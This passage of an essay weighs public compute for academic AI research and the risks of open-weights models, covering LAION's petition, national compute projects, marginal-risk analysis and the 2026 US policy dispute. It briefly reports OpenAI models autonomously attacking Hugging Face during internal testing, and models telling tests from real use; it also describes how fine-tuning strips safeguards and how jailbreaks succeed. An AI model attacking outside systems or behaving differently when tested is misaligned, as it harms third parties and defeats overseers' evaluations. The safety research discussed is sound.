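The boldest proposal came from LAION, whose petition on openPetition, *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), asked the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to build a "CERN" for open-source AI, after the physics laboratory that European governments fund together. LAION wanted at least 100,000 state-of-the-art accelerators (GPUs or similar chips), open-source models on the scale of GPT-4, and oversight by democratic institutions. It also wanted safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those in biology, where experts could study dangerous developments. LAION presented this as a better route to safety than slowing research.

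LAION's target of 100,000 chips was sensible for its time. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2023, performs about $10^{15}$ half-precision operations a second. At 30 per cent utilisation, 100,000 of them could have repeated GPT-4's training in about eight days and Grok 4's in a little over six months. The facility would have put public research at or near the frontier if governments had built it quickly and devoted much of it to single runs. By November 2026, Epoch AI put the largest known data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, fifteen times LAION's target.

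The petition received 3,627 signatures between March and June 2023, and openPetition lists it as failed. The site gives a submission date of 1 June but also states that the petitioner never submitted it.

Smaller projects have gone ahead. In 2025, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia awarded Ai2 $152 million for the Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure (OMAI) project. Its new cluster came into use in May 2026. Ai2 leads the project with four universities and uses the cluster to develop AI models for science, and it can publish their data, code and intermediate versions. Early results include Molmo 2, a model that can follow objects through a video.

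OMAI is close to what Rish argued for, although Nvidia, which benefits when more people train models, contributed 77 million dollars of its budget. Its budget is also tiny by commercial standards. Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so OMAI's whole budget would have covered about a day and a half of that spending.

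Switzerland has produced a fully open national model, Apertus. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a public consortium trained it on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and training code. This is the closest any country has come to carrying out Rish's plan, and no company had to lead the data work.

Canada's plans are larger but less advanced. BetaKit's *Canada opens applications to build a public AI supercomputer* reports that the government has offered up to 890 million Canadian dollars to whoever will design, build and run the machine. Applications closed on 1 June 2026 (Government of Canada's *AI Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program*), so it is still some way off. The government intends it for businesses as well as researchers.

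In October 2026 Canada also announced that it would join the European supercomputer programme (McLauchlan, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*, 2026). A week later its federal budget proposed financial backing for 500 megawatts of domestic computing capacity (NetNewsLedger, *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre*, 2026). If each megawatt supported as much computing as it does in one large Anthropic and Amazon data centre, that would be equivalent to about 320,000 H100s, three times what LAION asked for. But *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Nichols, 2026) presents the plan mainly as help for startups that larger firms are crowding out. Governments may be more willing to pay for computing on this scale when the purpose is industrial, and academics can't assume that much of it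 will reach them.

INCITE now supports more AI, mostly for the natural sciences. For 2026 it chose 75 projects from 143 proposals (U.S. Department of Energy's *INCITE program awards supercomputing time to 75 high-impact projects* (2025)). Of the ten projects it highlighted, one received 1.3 million node-hours for foundation models to help design drugs that target RNA, and another received a million for foundation models of materials. None of the ten is about general-purpose language models or AI safety.

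### Examining models instead of building them

Besiroglu and colleagues lean towards the view that if universities can't train the largest models, they should examine the ones companies make instead. They want public compute to go first to interpretability, safety and subjects that industry neglects. They also recommend independent audits and "structured access", in which a developer lets outside researchers study a closed model under agreed conditions.

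Researchers can do much useful scrutiny of models without training any themselves. For example, they can test whether a model gives dangerous advice without knowing how its developer made it. But the developer decides who gets structured access and what they may do with it, and researchers can't answer some questions even with generous access to a finished model. To find out whether a kind of data causes a particular behaviour, they normally have to train one model with the data and another without it. The continual pretraining study on Summit worked this way.

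The objection is right about the largest models but goes too far if it means academics shouldn't train any. Research on what causes models' behaviour requires many controlled runs at moderate size, which suit public machines better than one enormous run. Some behaviours may appear only at larger scales, and to study those, academics will need to test their conclusions on companies' models.

Even examining models takes compute, and many academics have very little. In *From Campus to Community Part Two*, Ruff (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which most academic AI researchers had access to only a few GPUs and a large majority couldn't run the experiments they wanted. BetaKit's *Mila partners with Hypertec and 5C to launch Sovereign AI Research Hub* (2025) reports that most of the AI researchers interviewed for a Canadian federal consultation said demand for public compute often exceeded supply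 and affected which projects they chose.

### Chips without engineers

Funding for chips can fail if universities lack the people to use them. Training on thousands of GPUs requires specialists who can divide a model among them and handle hardware failures during a run. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that doctoral research is usually done by individuals or small teams, who rarely have such staff. Universities also struggle to keep senior people. Ruff describes research by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, who counted 211 departures of AI faculty from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded companies. The departures also affected students, as the universities went on to produce fewer AI entrepreneurs.

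The Summit project is evidence on both sides. The team assembled the engineering skills it needed, but several members were not from universities. The collaboration also had no permanent institution to keep the models up to date after the award ended.

The better programmes seem to pay for more than machine time. OMAI's money went to an institute with a standing team of researchers and engineers, and Canada's offer covers running the supercomputer as well as building it. Ruff also notes that the recent growth in new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada has gone into academic jobs. Access to powerful computers might help keep these people in academia, though nobody has shown that it does. The objection therefore counts against handing out machine time alone, which is roughly what INCITE does.

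### Open weights from companies

The hardest objection for Rish is that academics may no longer need public compute to get strong open models. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many developers' models, had open weights. Seven of those eight were Chinese, according to Mozilla. Researchers can download such models for free, and they have made good use of earlier company releases. After Google published its language model BERT in 2018, the number of NeurIPS papers studying it rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021.

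These models are also not far behind the closed frontier. In May 2026, the date of the latest overall measurement in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months, up from about three months in October 2025. The gap is wider on some skills. In October 2026 Epoch found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had earlier estimated a cybersecurity lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

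The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so four months is probably an underestimate. Even ten months is much shorter than the four-year gap in compute between Rish's award and Grok 4.

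The supply of open models depends on companies' plans. Meta, which had published the weights of its LLaMA models, released Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own service, but Mozilla reports that a major US lab returned to open weights during the summer. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, calls open models "a lifeline for academic research" but asks who will keep paying for them. Volunteers can write software in their own time, whereas training a model also takes expensive hardware and energy. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, thinks Chinese industrial policy probably explains much of the current abundance of open models. A public training programme would offer some protection against a change in that policy.

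Weights alone also leave out much of what researchers want to know. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Without the data, a researcher can't properly check whether a model solved a test problem or had already seen the answer, or trace a false claim to the training documents it came from. Yuan He, formerly of Oxford, used OLMo to study how the frequency of names in the training text leads a model to treat equivalent facts differently, and said the work was possible only with a fully open model.

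## Whether open weights make AI safer or more dangerous

In her April 2024 keynote, Rish opposed halting AI development because she thought stopping progress might be as dangerous as the outcomes people feared. She was responding to 2023 open letters that called for a pause. The best known called for all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio, the founder of Mila and Rish's colleague there.

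Rish said that when it seemed such proposals might affect government decisions, several people in the field responded by setting up an online community called AI Optimists. She said she was involved, but named Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope as its creators and most active members. She said the community wants people to be free to use and contribute to AI without "overly strict regulations". She saw dangers both in completely uncontrolled development and in too much control.

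She illustrated the point with a science-fiction story, *The Gentle Seduction*. In Rish's retelling, the main character's mind travels the galaxy and learns what happened to civilisations that went through runaway technological change. Some went too fast and met with disaster. Others slowly died out because their governments were so scared of the dangers that they stifled progress. The survivors had "proceeded with caution, without fear", and Rish thought people should do the same.

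Nearly everyone in the debate could accept that moral, since they disagree about which rules are too strict. It also doesn't settle whether publishing a model's weights is cautious. In Rish's own example of a misbehaving model, which didn't involve criminals, her team asked an older model that handles images and text whether to help an old woman across the road. The model answered no, because she was a burden to society. Rish suggested training such models on human feedback. That helps a developer who wants a well-behaved model, but anyone who downloads the weights can use similar training to remove the good behaviour.

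### The case for each side

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) give a careful version of the case for openness in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Stella Biderman, Rish's co-investigator on the INCITE project, was one of the 25 authors. They argue that researchers need weights for several kinds of safety and security work. When companies retire closed models, researchers can no longer repeat old experiments on them, and the safeguards on closed models can get in the way of research.

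Kapoor and colleagues' other main argument is that the developer of a closed model decides alone what counts as acceptable behaviour, while users of an open model can make their own choices. But the researchers doubt that open models will loosen the hold of a few companies on chips and computing. This limits how far open weights can address Rish's worry about concentration of power, which starts with compute.

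Closed models, whose weights are kept private, can also be dangerous. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. OpenAI later revealed that its own models had carried out the attack during internal testing (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*).

The main argument against openness is that nobody can take back a release. If the developer of a closed model finds a dangerous flaw, it can fix the model for all users, block an abusive customer or withdraw the service. A developer that has published the weights can release a better version, but the old copies remain. The safeguards are also easy to remove. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues note in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that several hundred steps or fewer of further training consistently undo existing protections.

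The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, warned in its second update (2025) that open-weights models were less than a year behind the best closed ones and that this was changing the risks. The 2026 edition found misuse harder to prevent and trace when the weights are open, according to IISD's summary. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it isn't a call to keep weights private, and it does not necessarily represent Bengio's views.

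### Marginal risk

A criminal without an open model still has search engines, textbooks and closed models. Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed that analysts should measure marginal risk, the harm an open model makes possible beyond what closed models and existing tools already allow. In symbols:

$$\text{marginal risk} = R_{\text{open}} - R_{\text{baseline}}$$

Here $R_{\text{open}}$ is the risk with the open model available and $R_{\text{baseline}}$ is the risk without it.

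One of their examples is information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. An analyst using their six-step framework would start by describing the threat, including the attacker's skills and resources. If the attacker is one person with basic training in biology, the analyst would then work out what this person could already do with public information, and what defences exist, such as checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA.

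The fourth step is to measure what the open model adds. Researchers could give volunteers a harmless laboratory task, letting some use the model and others only a search engine. If 12 per cent succeeded with the model and 10 per cent without it (invented figures), the model would have raised the success rate by two percentage points, even if all its answers were correct. The analyst would then consider how easily society could defend against the extra risk, and finally state the uncertainties and assumptions.

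Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, on threats ranging from bioweapons to voice-cloning scams. They found the analysis incomplete in six. These studies weren't enough to show that open models had increased the risk, though they were not necessarily wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that accurate information about pathogens was already on the internet. That was more reassuring in 2024 than it is now. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. If open models trail closed ones by four to ten months, they had probably matched Claude Opus 4's general capabilities by spring 2026.

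Failing to rule out a risk is much weaker evidence than demonstrating it, and general ability is not the same as skill in biology. Still, closed models with safeguards are now an important baseline for judging open models, alongside the internet. Compared with a closed model, an equally capable open one adds whatever harm the safeguards were preventing, and nobody seems to have measured that harm well.

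The framework is also weaker when developers publish one model after another, because each new open model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Every release can then look nearly harmless while the total risk keeps growing.

### Research that needed open weights

Much of what researchers know about the weakness of safeguards comes from work on models whose weights they could change. A 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top, and a little further training can bring a hidden ability back. In 2025 Che and colleagues compared ways of protecting models against such retraining and found that the best was circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. Experiments like these require access to the weights, whereas someone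 using a closed model through a chat service sees only its output.

A company's own staff can make such discoveries by running the same experiments on its closed models. Open weights let people outside the big developers make them too, and let others check the results. DeepSeek's R1, released in 2025, gave independent safety researchers a model close to the frontier.

This supports what Rish herself said about examining models, but the texts she signed go further. The 2023 Mozilla statement called openness "an antidote, not a poison". LAION's comparison with Linux works for accidental faults but poorly for misuse, because people install a Linux security update to protect themselves, whereas a criminal has no reason to replace a model that helps him with a safer one.

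### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

If safeguards are easy to remove from a finished model, developers could instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it from the start. O'Brien and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford tested this idea in 2025. The team included Biderman and Quentin Anthony, who had both worked on the Summit project.

They built a two-stage filter. The first stage searched each training document for terms typical of hazardous biology, using a list that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 specialist documents. If a document contained at least two of these terms, a small classifier judged whether its content was really a concern. More than 90 per cent of documents never reached the classifier, so the whole filter added less than 1 per cent to the compute needed for training.

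The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the first stage had flagged, or 8.4 per cent of documents in the main training phase and 9.4 per cent in a short final phase. For a milder version, they used the classifier in the final phase and removed only 5 per cent of documents in that phase.

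To measure the effect safely, the researchers used multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons but harmless in itself. They had trained the models long enough for those trained on unfiltered data to score 50 per cent on this test, where guessing would score 25. Filtering suppressed the knowledge about as well as the best methods applied after training, with no visible loss of other abilities.

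The difference was bigger when the researchers attacked their own models by training them further on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with the older safeguards. This is good evidence that a developer can make an open model harder to misuse.

Filtering is not a complete defence. A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking helped with this problem, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the missing information. The 300 million tokens were only about a twentieth of 1 per cent of what each model had been trained on, so a well-funded attacker could retrain a model on far more.

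Filtering is probably less useful against hacking, because hacking requires many of the same skills as ordinary programming. It also works only if developers choose to do it. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should make safer open models a national priority, partly because most of the capable ones are Chinese.

The study also supports Rish's case for public compute. Training each model took about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, or about 3 per cent of her INCITE award at the 30 per cent utilisation assumed earlier. An academic team with a similar award could train a set of such models. O'Brien and colleagues released their models so that others could study how removing part of the training data changes a model.

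### Supervised access to closed models

Supervised access to closed models, which Besiroglu and colleagues recommended, can let researchers answer some safety questions without anyone publishing the weights. For example, testers can try to get past a model's safeguards through ordinary use. According to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report*, sophisticated attackers in tests still succeeded about half the time within ten attempts.

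That figure also matters for marginal risk. If attackers can often get past a closed model's safeguards, an equally capable open model adds less to what they can already do.

An inspector inside a company could also learn how it tested and monitored a model, which the published weights would not show. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, happened during OpenAI's internal testing, and outsiders learned who was responsible when OpenAI told them.

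But supervised access depends on the developer's cooperation, and the public may be unable to check what an inspector saw. Open weights let a researcher who distrusts a result rerun the experiment without asking permission. Inspecting companies is therefore useful alongside research on open models, but it is a poor replacement for that research.

Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities may go undetected in testing before release. This matters more for an open model because its developer cannot recall the weights after a problem is discovered.

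### The American dispute of 2026

In July 2024 the US government saw no need to restrict open models for the time being, Fortune (2024) reported. Two years later it was considering restrictions on Chinese ones. The immediate cause was Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released by the Chinese startup Moonshot AI on 16 July 2026. It scored near the top of industry benchmarks and was much cheaper than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*.

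Officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition", quoted in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).

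The industry answered with an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that many independent teams will find more vulnerabilities, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also asked the government to expand access to compute for researchers and startups, which is close to what Rish had wanted.

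Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models* that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open models would do nothing to stop misuse, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

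Amodei disagreed with the letter on whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years. His objection is stronger in biology than in computer security. Software companies can often fix a flaw within weeks, so a lag of several months between closed and open models gives them useful time to prepare. The same lag would do little to help anyone developing a vaccine. The letter mostly discusses cybersecurity, and its signatories don't show that their argument also applies to biology.

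Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many of the signatories have a business interest in open ones, as The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out. These financial interests are a reason to rely more on tests than on either side's assurances.

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the government told companies in August about a voluntary review of advanced AI models that would exclude open ones. Chinese open models were exempt too, according to The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models*. Tech Brew suggested that the government likely exempted open models because users can strip out safeguards after a review and because an exemption might encourage American companies to publish more models.

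The first reason is weak because a review can also measure what a model can do without its safeguards, which is most useful before an irreversible release. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of mid-October, the government had not put Chinese developers of open models on its trade blacklist.

Rish's name is not on the July letter, which only organisations signed. More than 270 had done so by 3 August, according to Microsoft. EleutherAI and Together AI are on the list, but Mila, LAION and Nolano.ai are not. Another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed on 28 July and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Its 1,324 signatories were employees of frontier AI companies (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*), so it was not meant for academics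 like Rish. Neither letter is evidence of what she thought about the dispute.

### Room for exceptions

The April 2023 letter to the European Parliament, which Rish supported, is compatible with restricting some models. LAION wrote that it championed AI oversight and wanted rules for foundation models to be proportionate to their "actual risk". It argued that a system's risk depends on its data, computing resources and intended use. Such rules could exempt RedPajama-INCITE and still cover a model like Kimi K3. LAION's wording fits Rish's later call for caution better than it fits a claim that every model should be open.

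LAION's proposals are also fairly close to Amodei's position. He welcomed proposals to test the most capable models and exempt less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities. That exemption would probably cover everything Rish's group trained on Summit. One difference is that LAION wanted public research facilities to host the testing of high-risk systems, which would give academics a role in the testing.

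Amodei, like LAION, did not say what should happen to an open model that fails its tests. Just Security suggests that governments could make access to their markets conditional on passing. That would give companies a reason to test their models before publishing them, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading a model that had failed.
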